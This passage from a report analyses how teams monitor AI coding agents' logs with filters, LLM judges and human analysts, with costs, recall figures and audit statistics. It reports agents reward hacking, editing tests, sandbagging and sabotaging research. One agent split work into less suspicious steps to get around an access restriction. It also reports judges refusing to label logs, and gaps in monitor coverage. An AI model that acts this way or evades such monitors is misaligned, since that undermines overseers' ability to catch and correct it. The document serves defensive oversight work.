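These scores are averages of the F1 scores for hacked and clean runs, so they don't mean that the judge caught 45% or 63% of the hacks. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set like this. A judge can score lower than that if it flags very few runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 had this problem as a judge. Every run it flagged was a real hack, but it missed most hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it could compare ten runs.

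The judges named the type of hack more accurately as the share of clean runs in a group rose, up to 90%, the highest share tested. A team running a cascade could give its reviewer the same help by putting a few cleared segments from similar tasks next to each escalated one. The benefit is less certain when real problems are very rare, because every large group in TRACE contained at least one hack.

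A second opinion from another leading model may add little, because different models seem to make largely the same mistakes on these trajectories. The three best judges agreed with each other on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single model agreed with itself when it repeated the test (90.1%). The judges were much better at recognising manipulated tests than hacks that depend on context, such as misuse of a tool or of leaked information.

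Zheng and colleagues got a far worse result when they gave an LLM the task, the trajectory and the benchmark's verdict, and asked whether the agent had hacked the task. By majority vote over three trials, the model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. These percentages are consistent with 40 runs of each kind, with 26 hacks missed and 25 clean runs flagged.

A judge that learned nothing from the text would flag hacks and clean runs equally often. This one flagged clean runs nearly twice as often as hacks, a gap unlikely to be chance, and reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 64% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory alone contains too little information, which would explain a score near 50% but not one well below it. Some of the gap may arise because the judge defined reward hacking differently from the human labellers,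 which could make it systematically wrong. They point out that benchmarks disagree about whether reward hacking includes failed attempts and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit.

The full system also records what happens outside the agent's view, such as which files the checker read and where the score came from. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 cases and was right in 121 of them, which is 96% of its verdicts and 84% of all cases. The two tests used different runs, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is so large that the additional evidence almost certainly helped.

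Hall and Thompson got much better results on transcripts that METR had collected from its own tests and human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5's recall on reward hacking was 98%, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

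That ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. Zhang found that two kinds of misbehaviour each occurred in severe form in about 2% of real coding sessions. If 2% of 100,000 sessions were bad, a judge with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch 1,960 of them and raise 4,900 false alarms. In the running example, the same judge would catch 98 problems and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such judges are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but don't yet look feasible where catching nearly every case is important. A team can subtract the expected number of false alarms from the total number of alerts, but it can't tell which alerts are false without more review.

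The tests described so far give very different pictures of the same basic method:

| Test | Origin of the runs | Bad runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hall and Thompson | METR's tests of agents | Nearly all | 5% |
| StepShield, new incident patterns | Written by LLMs | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Terminal Wrench, complete logs | Agents told to look for hacks | 82% | 5% |
| StepShield, familiar patterns | Written by LLMs | 62% | 36.4% |
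| BenchShield, trajectory only | Public benchmark runs | 35% | 62.5% |

StepShield's two rows come from the same judge with the same prompt, so differences between the judge models alone don't explain the spread. The choice of runs matters at least as much. A judge does well when the misbehaviour is visible in the text and the labellers used the same definition of it as the judge. A team can't tell from a published score whether both conditions hold for its own logs, so it needs labels for a sample of the cases its own filter escalates.

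The prompt also affects how many bad runs the reviewer catches. On the familiar patterns, StepShield's judge caught 52% of bad runs when asked only whether each step was safe, and 62% when the prompt also included a list of violation types with examples. Asking it to reason first raised this to 64% but took nearly three times as long.

Some judges also refuse to label logs. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have fixed this. An automated cascade needs to escalate any segment that a judge refuses to label, or the segment could drop out of review unnoticed.

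### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it wants to do something outside these limits, it has to ask. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how Auto-review answers these requests in place of the user. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

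| Stage | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The sandbox is the first filter and clears 92.8% of the actions. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews of harmless actions to adjust the sandbox's limits, for example by allowing one specific test command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve everything.

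Trębacz and colleagues measured Auto-review's recall on synthetic dangerous actions. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed a prompt injection. The second figure covers running outside code, exposing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If they're right, the test set's labels were wrong for those cases, and the 90.2% doesn't accurately measure recall on dangerous actions. On a third test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review scored 96.1%, but a whole trajectory counted as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any one of its actions.

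Auto-review has no separate false-positive rate. It approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 0.9%, and some of those denials were presumably correct. If dangerous requests are rare, its false-positive rate on this traffic can't be much above 0.9%. Auto mode's full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Auto mode's includes calls that the fast filter cleared and the two companies' agents send different kinds of actions to review.

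Auto-review can't catch harm inside the sandbox. Like auto mode, it would not have received the invoice agent's edit to the test file. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead auto-review, and that it shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

### A permission prompt and an analyst's case

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the 1,053 paid testers refused 143 of the planted dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers refused and how many only auto mode blocked, and the rest of this table is calculated from those counts.

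| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. The experiment has no matching figure for false alarms because Anthropic counted only what happened to the planted commands.

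The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session. An analyst checking auto mode's alerts in the running example would similarly see mostly harmless cases, with about 48 false alerts for every real one.

An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention, because when nearly all requests are harmless, careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly all of them. Anthropic takes its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many click through without reading, but Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Planting a known dangerous case, as Anthropic did, distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones, and a team could test its analysts the same way.

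The experiment may tell us less about analysts, because a permission prompt differs from an escalated case. The prompt interrupts someone's other work, and refusing it delays that work. It covers one command, usually with no sign that anything is wrong. An analyst's main task is the review, and the analyst can read the surrounding steps and knows that a filter or an LLM found something suspicious. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

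Small studies of people who review logs as their main task show much better results than 13.6%. Felicia and colleagues had three security engineers read 100 bad StepShield runs one step at a time and mark the first suspicious step. The engineers' recall was 95%, and their joint Early Intervention Rate was 0.92. But no run had more than 20 steps. Because every run was bad, the engineers never had to stay alert through hundreds of harmless cases, and the study couldn't measure how often they would have flagged a clean run.

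Longer and subtler cases are much harder even for specialists. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes audits of complete research projects containing 33 acts of sabotage. Between three and six people audited each project, and together they identified 17 of the 33 at least partly. Two AI models, Astra and Fable 5.1, each audited every project twice and also identified 17. With half credit for partial answers, the people scored 47.0% and the models 42.4% and 45.5%. The human score pools several auditors' reports per project. Single reports by the models were probably better at identifying sabotage than single reports by people, although the models couldn't run experiments to check their suspicions.

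Fatigue from prompts probably doesn't explain why the human auditors missed 16 acts of sabotage, since they examined one project at a time and knew they were supposed to look for problems. For cases like these, replacing people who click through prompts with hired analysts would remove one cause of error, but several analysts working on the same case would still miss about half of the problems.

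## Dividing a fixed budget among the stages

If a cascade's filter costs c₁ per segment, its reviewer costs c₂ per segment, and the filter escalates a share e of all segments, then

cost per segment = c₁ + e × c₂

Having the reviewer read everything would cost c₂ per segment, so a filter saves money if c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂. The team pays c₁ on every segment but c₂ only on escalated ones, so the filter stage can easily take more of the budget than the review stage. With the 10% escalation rate of the running example, this happens once the filter costs more than a tenth as much per segment as the reviewer.

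### What $1,000 a day buys

Suppose the reviewer in the running example costs $0.01 per segment and the team has $1,000 a day. Reviewing all million segments would cost $10,000, so the team can afford to review a tenth of them. If that tenth is chosen at random, it contains about 10 of the day's 100 problems, and a reviewer with 90% recall confirms nine. If the filter chooses it instead, it contains 90 problems, and the same reviewer confirms 81. A rule-based filter costs practically nothing.

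A small model might do better than the rules. If it costs $100 a day, the team has $900 left for 90,000 reviews. If the 90,000 segments it escalates contain 95 of the problems, the reviewer confirms 85 or 86 instead of 81, so the model is worth buying. It would not be worth buying if they contained fewer than 90. The $100 price is a high estimate, since Belenky and colleagues' estimate for their encoder works out to about $1 per million runs.

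Felicia and colleagues apply the cost formula to StepShield's hybrid monitor, counting the regular expressions as free and the LLM judge as $0.0003 per step. The judge reads 25.8% of the steps, so monitoring 1,000 steps costs about $0.08, 74% less than the $0.30 it would cost to judge every step. The saving hardly depends on how common bad runs are. When they raised the share of bad runs from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Extending that trend implies that the monitor sends the judge about 25% of the steps in clean runs and 35% of those in bad runs, so the judge reads a lot of harmless text even when every run is clean.

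The calculation leaves out the cost of errors. The hybrid missed more bad runs than the judge alone and wrongly flagged 44.4% of clean runs, compared with the judge's 5.6%. At about 13 steps per run, the hybrid saves roughly $2.80 per 1,000 clean runs but raises 388 more false alarms. That is less than a cent per extra false alarm, and paying a person to spend one minute on each would cost far more. Felicia and colleagues also project savings of $74 million over five years for an industry that starts with 900,000 monitored agents. The first-year savings come to about $8 per agent.

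### Which segments to review first

The segments that a filter could escalate differ in how likely they are to be problems, and also in how much harm a problem would do and how hard it is to recognise. For each segment, let p be the probability that it shows a real problem, h the harm that the team averts by finding it, r the reviewer's recall on segments of that kind, and c the cost of the review. The expected harm averted per dollar is

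priority = p × h × r / c

The team should review segments in descending order of priority until the money runs out. To see why, suppose it reviews segments like B and skips segments like A, although A has the higher priority. Moving a dollar from B to A would avert more harm at the same cost, so the original plan wasn't the best one. Only a plan that takes the segments in order leaves no such improvement. (The last review may not fit the remaining budget exactly, but this hardly matters when a review costs a cent.)

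The numbers in this table are invented:

| Segment | Probability of a problem | Harm averted | Reviewer's recall | Cost | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `make clean`, shown with the Makefile | 1% | $1,000 | 90% | $0.02 | $450 |
| Deletion on a live database, shown with 20 earlier steps | 0.1% | $20,000 | 80% | $0.04 | $400 |
| Test deleted during a bug fix | 2% | $50 | 90% | $0.01 | $90 |
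| `make clean`, shown without the Makefile | 1% | $1,000 | 5% | $0.01 | $50 |
| New test added | 0.01% | $50 | 90% | $0.01 | $0.45 |

The database deletion ranks far above the deleted test, although it is one-twentieth as likely to be a problem. The two `make clean` rows describe the same segment, but only one includes the Makefile, which determines what the command deletes. Including it doubles the price of the review but makes the review nine times as valuable per dollar.

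Harm averted means only the harm that finding the problem can still prevent or repair. Restoring a deleted table from a good backup may take an hour if someone notices the deletion today, but the team may lose a week's data if no one notices until the backup has expired. The rule also treats segments as separate, so it overvalues further segments of an incident the reviewer has already confirmed. A team can correct for this by lowering the priority of the other segments from the same run.

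If h, r and c are the same for every segment, the rule reduces to reviewing the most probable problems first. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It concerns tests that may flag only a fixed share of harmless cases. Among these, none catches more real problems than a test that flags every case whose likelihood ratio is above some cut-off. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among real problems than among harmless cases. By Bayes' rule,

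odds of a problem = base odds × likelihood ratio

The base odds are the same for every segment, so ranking by likelihood ratio and ranking by probability give the same order. The lemma assumes a limit on false positives, while a review budget limits all escalations. These limits are nearly the same when problems are rare, because nearly all escalations are then false positives. In the running example, 99,990 of the filter's 100,080 flags are harmless.

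Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi set up their tests in the same way in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). They simulated about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some of the harmful ones, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and in others a tool's output contains a prompt injection. For each monitor, they then looked for the threshold that catches as many harmful transcripts as possible while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

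Some monitors had no usable threshold because too many transcripts tied for the top score. One monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless transcripts in the prompt injection set, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag at least 63% of them. A team with money to review only 10% would have to choose among the tied transcripts at random. A rule filter that outputs only yes or no has the same problem when it flags more than the team can afford to review. Averaging several scores from the same monitor breaks some ties, and Pramod and colleagues averaged five for most models. Even so, with a stricter limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack for one model had no usable threshold.

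### Why scores need calibration

A filter that ranks segments by probability alone only has to get the order right. If the ranking multiplies probability by harm, the scores must also be calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the segments that score 0.2 are real problems.

Ranking segments by score times harm can put them in the wrong order if the scores are calibrated for a different base rate. Suppose a filter's scores are calibrated for a test set in which half of the segments are bad. It gives a test edit 0.99 and a database command 0.90, and the database command would do ten times as much harm. Multiplying score by harm gives 0.99 for the test edit and 9 for the database command, which puts the database command first. But at the running example's base rate of one in 10,000, the scores correspond to probabilities of about 0.98% and 0.09%. The products are then 0.0098 and 0.0090,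 so the test edit should go first.

The scores were in the right order. The mistake was treating 0.99 and 0.90 as nearly equal, when the test edit is 11 times as likely to be a problem. The same mistake can occur when a team merges flags from two filters, such as a rule's severity level and a small model's score, into one list.

To calibrate a filter, a team can group past segments by score and replace each score with the share of segments in its group that contained real problems. For low scores, the team has to spend part of the budget on random checks, because the reviewer otherwise never reads those segments.

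### Fifty human reviews a day

Now suppose people can check 50 alerts a day, which is about one analyst's full working day at nine or ten minutes per alert. The LLM reviewer still has 90% recall and wrongly confirms 4% of the harmless segments it reads. The last column shows how many real cases the analyst finds if they check the alerts in random order.

| Policy | Daily cost before human review | Problems confirmed | False alerts | Real cases in 50 human reviews |
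|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review a random tenth | $1,000 | 9 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| Rules, then reviewer | $1,000 | 81 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| Small model, then reviewer | $1,000 | 85.5 | 3,600 | 1.2 |
| Review everything | $10,000 | 90 | 40,000 | 0.1 |

With the rules as the filter, the analyst finds about one real case a day, and about 80 other real problems that the LLM has confirmed are left among 4,000 false alerts. The small model, which earlier looked worth buying, now adds only about one real case every six days. Reviewing everything costs ten times as much as reviewing a random tenth and gives the analyst no more real cases. These estimates probably overstate the LLM reviewer's errors somewhat, because it would likely make fewer mistakes on segments that the filter rates as harmless.

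Human time is therefore the limiting factor, and spending more on the LLM can even make the analyst find real cases less often. Suppose the team doubles its LLM budget to screen another 100,000 segments, which contain five more problems. False alerts double to 8,000, and the analyst now finds a real case only every other day.

The order in which the analyst reads the alerts makes a much bigger difference. Say that 10 of the 81 confirmed problems are severe, such as lost data, and that the reviewer also rates each alert's severity. It rates eight of the ten severe problems and two of the 71 minor ones as severe. The result then depends on how many false alerts look severe too:

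| Reading order | Alerts rated severe | Severe cases found a day | Minor cases found a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | – | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Severe first, if 2% of false alerts look severe | 90 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Severe first, if 20% of false alerts look severe | 810 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Reviewing alerts in random order, the analyst finds a severe case about every eight days. Ranking by severity raises this to more than four a day if few false alerts look severe. If a fifth of false alerts look severe, the analyst finds fewer real cases in total than in random order, but about four times as many severe ones. Ranking is still a better use of the day if a severe case does much more harm than a minor one. This applies the allocation rule to the analyst's minutes.

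When human time is scarce, a low false-positive rate in the LLM reviewer can also matter more than high recall. Felicia and colleagues tested several models as StepShield's judge. On the new incident patterns, GPT-4.1-mini, the model used for their main results, cost $0.30 per 1,000 steps, caught 95% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean runs. OpenAI's o4-mini cost $0.40, caught 88% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean runs. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 and was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini.

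Suppose these rates applied to single segments in the running example. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reviewer, the analyst would find a real case on about three days out of four. o4-mini costs a third more, so the team could review only 75,000 segments with it. If those contained 85 problems, the analyst would find about five real cases a day. o4-mini's advantage is uncertain, because its false-alarm rate of 0.9% comes from one false alarm in 108 clean runs, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate of 5.6% comes from six.

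### Whether a third stage pays

The team could also have a more thorough model check the alerts before the analyst reads them. Suppose this model costs $0.10 per alert because it inspects the changed files. To stay within $1,000, the team would have to cut the first review to about 71,000 segments, which might contain 85 problems. If the second model keeps 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 210 alerts remain, a third of them correct. The analyst would then find 16 real problems a day instead of one. If the model dismisses only half of the false alerts, which is more likely when it has no new evidence, the analyst would find about two a day.

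*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) examines how many stages a cascade should have, using cascades that answer questions. A cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a more expensive model if the first model's confidence is below a threshold. The study covers eight models, nine ways of measuring confidence and five sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge, facts and programming. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched for the best combination of models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

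Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the rest. This is partly because longer cascades have more settings that can overfit the questions used in the search. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

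The main explanation is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the next. Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores that were much better than the real ones (an AUC of 0.9, compared with between 0.63 and 0.80). When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the five sets of questions, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. The gain disappeared when equally accurate scores also reflected how hard the question was for all the models, because some of the budget then went to escalating questions that the later models also got wrong.

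The same thing can happen in log review when a second LLM rereads a suspicious but harmless test edit. Otherwise, the results don't transfer directly, because Bouchard's cascades have no human reviewer whose time an additional model could save, and wrong answers are far more common than real problems are in logs. Viola and Jones's face detector did benefit from many stages, because the early ones needed almost no computation and faces were extremely rare. Kramár and colleagues mention a similar design for language models, in which every stage is a probe that needs more computation than the one before.

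Bouchard also derives a version of the allocation rule for several thresholds. At the best setting, the last dollar spent at each threshold brings the same gain, because otherwise the team could do better by moving money between thresholds. A simple search based on this idea came within 0.12 points of trying every combination. By the same rule, if a log review team expects another $100 of escalations to uncover 0.5 severe cases and another $100 of checks on alerts to uncover 2, it should raise the filter's threshold and spend the money on the alerts.

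### The cost of rereading

The cost formula treats c₂ as fixed, but the price of a review depends on how much of the log the reviewer reads. Pramod and colleagues split the cost of monitoring a run into two parts:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written

A monitor that rereads the log from the start at every step reads one step, then two, then three, and so on. For a log of n steps of equal length, it reads n(n + 1)/2 steps in total, compared with n for a monitor that reads each step once. If the log is ten times as long, the rereading monitor has to read about a hundred times as many steps.

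In the long research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, the lead agent made some 554 tool calls and produced about 1.4 million tokens. If its steps were equally long, the reviewer would read the following amounts:

| What the reviewer reads | Tokens |
|---|---:|
| The whole record once, at the end | 1.4 million |
| Every step, each with the five before it | 8.5 million |
| Every step, each with everything before it | 400 million |
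| A tenth of the steps, each with everything before it | 40 million |

If a filter escalates a tenth of the steps and the reviewer gets the full history each time, the reviewer reads about 28 times as much text as in one reading of the finished record. An escalated step comes on average halfway through the run, so two escalations use as much text as reading the whole run once. For review after the fact, a filter should therefore escalate very few steps per run, send short windows, or pass on the whole run for a single reading. Providers often charge less for text that their model has already processed, which lowers the price of rereading but not the amount of text.

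A check before each action can't wait for the end of the run, and for such a check, reading the earlier messages may be worth the extra computation. Pramod and colleagues asked one model, Gemma 4, to rate how harmful an agent's latest action was, with and without those messages. At a false-positive rate of at most 10%, including them raised recall from 78% to 94% on requests that a user had split into parts, and from 82% to nearly 100% on prompt injections.

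Longer reasoning helped much less. Asking Gemma to reason step by step made it write 49 to 80 times as many tokens and raised its AUC on the split requests by 0.013 to 0.036. When asked to do the same, Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many tokens as it had without step-by-step reasoning, and its AUC fell slightly with all four prompts tested. Changing the question helped far more and took almost no extra computation. When Gemma rated the intention behind the whole conversation, its AUC on prompt injections was 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the harmless transcripts also contained injected instructions that the agent had ignored. When it rated the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.985.

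### The case for reading everything

OpenAI has shown that a company can have a strong model read almost all of its coding agents' logs. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models, covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic in March 2026. It read each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the tool output, within 30 minutes of its end and rated the severity of anything suspicious. In five months it read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

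At this alert volume, reading everything does not produce more false alerts than the analyst can handle, which was the main objection in the running example. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the system raised a moderate alert on at most one trajectory in 20,000. Its false-positive rate at that level was therefore no more than about 0.005%, compared with 4% for the reviewer in the example.

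Reading whole conversations also catches problems that a filter checking one step at a time would miss. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction, splitting the work into steps that looked less suspicious individually. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made such cases rarer.

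The low number of alerts doesn't show that the system finds most problems, since a monitor that misses nearly everything would also raise few alerts. The system flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but those cases were obvious enough for someone to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the system misses in real traffic.

Reading everything also requires that the logs reach the reviewer, because unmonitored traffic limits recall just as a filter's misses do. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in July and August 2026 in which staff from METR and Redwood Research examined how much of OpenAI's agent traffic its monitoring system covered. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that the system could monitor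 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, but only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic that reached OpenAI's stronger models through another interface, the Responses API.

OpenAI has since described a system with more stages in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026): activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The reviewer can still read every log in such a system, with probes adding warnings to some of them.

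Whether a team should follow OpenAI's example depends largely on what a missed problem costs. In the running example, reviewing the tenth of segments that the filter selects costs $1,000 and yields 81 confirmed problems, or about $12 each. Reviewing the other 900,000 segments costs $9,000 and yields nine more, or $1,000 each. If the average problem is an altered test that costs $50 to fix, filtering is clearly the better choice. Reviewing everything is better if a problem does more than $1,000 of harm and people have time to check the additional alerts. They would not have time if the reviewer wrongly confirmed 4% of harmless segments, so the team should then first pay for a more accurate reviewer or a further check on the alerts.

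Reading everything is also more attractive when the reviewer reads each finished run only once. An agent that takes 100 equally long steps and rereads its history at each step processes about 50 times the length of its log. One review by an equally expensive model increases that amount by 2%. Even if the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated text, the review adds about 20% to the cost of the agent's input.

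The choice can differ between agents. Suppose some agents can change a live database, where a real problem would do $20,000 of avoidable harm. If one in 90,000 of their cleared segments contains a problem, as in the running example, reviewing a segment costs $0.01 and averts about $0.20 of harm on average, so the team should read all of them. For agents that work on disposable copies of a project, where a problem might cost $50, the same review averts about $0.0005 of harm, so the team should keep the filter.

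## Estimating what the filter missed

The choice between filtering and reading everything depended on the rate of real problems among cleared segments, which the running example assumes is one in 90,000. A real team has to estimate this rate, and ordinary review gives almost no information about it because reviewers read only the segments the filter escalates.

### Why flags reveal precision but not recall

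Suppose reviewers judge all 100,080 flagged segments correctly and find 90 real problems. They can calculate the filter's precision, 90/100,080, from those segments alone. Recall is 90 divided by the total number of real problems, including any in the 899,920 segments that nobody has read. The reviewers' records would be the same whether the filter missed ten problems (90% recall) or 910 (9% recall).

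Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a recall of 91%. But doctors check three-quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones.

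Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It scales each group up to its full size:

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and cleared cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of checked cases in each group that were bad. Here N₁p₁ is 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cancers, and N₂p₂ is 400 × 5/40, or 50. The corrected recall is therefore 67/(67 + 50), or 57%.

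The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who had a biopsy. Similarly, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision stays unbiased if only the test result decides which cases get a definitive check, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. A log team would break this condition if it read only the flags from projects whose owners had complained.

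The corrected figure is also unstable when the sample contains few misses, as it nearly always will for teams with good filters. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction because the researchers had found no misses. A single miss would have lowered the figure to 70%.

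### Auditing a random sample

To estimate p₂, a team can draw an audit sample, a random set of cleared segments that reviewers read anyway. If x of n audited segments are bad, the estimated number of misses is N₂ × x/n.

Suppose the team audits 1,000 of the 899,920 cleared segments and finds nothing. The estimate is zero, but there could still be many misses. If a share q of the cleared segments is bad, the probability that n random ones are all harmless is

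(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

This probability falls to 5% when qn is about 3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that q is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here 3/n is 0.3%, or about 2,700 misses. Since the filter caught 90 problems, its recall could be as low as 3%. Even with ten misses among the cleared segments, 99 out of 100 such audits would find none of them.

Lowering the limit to ten misses would take about 270,000 clean audits (3 × 899,920/10), or about 215,000 by an exact calculation that accounts for the sample being a large part of the whole. At $0.01 per review, 270,000 audits would cost $2,700 a day, nearly three times the $1,000 budget in the running example. The audits probably wouldn't all come out clean, either. If the filter had missed ten problems, the auditors would find three of them on average and would have only a 3% chance of finding none. A clean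 result is therefore likely only if the filter misses far fewer than ten.

The team could instead audit 1,000 segments a day for 270 days. If all of them were harmless, the team could estimate that the filter missed an average of at most ten a day over that period. By then, though, the agents and the filter would probably have changed.

These limits assume the auditors recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit on q rises to 3/(sn). In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, people correctly suspected sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and wrongly suspected it in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If log auditors recognised problems at the same rate as those people caught sabotage, a clean audit of 1,000 segments could still leave up to about 4,950 misses.

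Random audits are much better at exposing large failures. This table gives the chance that an audit of 1,000 segments a day includes at least one miss:

| Misses among the cleared segments each day | Chance in one day | Chance in 30 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 900 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 90 | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 28% |

A failure as large as those in the top rows can easily occur if a change in the log format breaks the filter, or if agents start doing something that nobody wrote a rule for. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a case of the second kind in a check of automatic detectors on agents' runs. Behaviour that the detection rule could not represent made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events that could be classified. A few dozen random audits would probably expose a gap of that size, provided that auditors are instructed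 to look for anything that went wrong and not only for known problems.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers had this problem before AI agents existed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case, and software often decides which ones people read. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded to estimate what share of all the discarded documents is relevant. That share is called elusion.

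A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. This led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). Two points is a wide margin when problems are rare. In the running example, two per cent of the cleared segments is about 18,000, or 180 times the number of real problems.

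A filter can also have low elusion and still have low recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff et al., 2026) gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review discards 900,000 documents, and 5% of those are relevant. It therefore misses 45,000 relevant documents, and its recall is 55%. Elusion becomes more misleading as the target becomes rarer. In the running example, a filter that flagged a tenth of all segments at random would have an elusion of 0.01%. It would miss 90% of the problems, even though 99.99% of the segments it cleared would be harmless.

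The margin of error for recall depends on the number of relevant documents in the sample. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that the often-quoted sample size of 385, which gives a margin of five points, refers to relevant documents only. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a team would need to draw about 3.85 million segments at random to find 385 real problems. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, conclude that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success". They add that the error has no limit if reviewers know how the documents were previously classified.

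An elusion test also misses reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample suggested 100% recall, but a blind expert review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. The software had passed relevant documents to human reviewers, who wrongly rejected them. In two recent cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, US courts refused to accept an elusion sample alone. They required samples from the documents that reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those they had never read.

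A log team should similarly audit the escalated segments that its reviewer cleared. In the running example, a reviewer with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate clears about 96,000 segments, including nine real problems. That is about one miss in 10,700 segments, eight times the rate among segments that the filter cleared.

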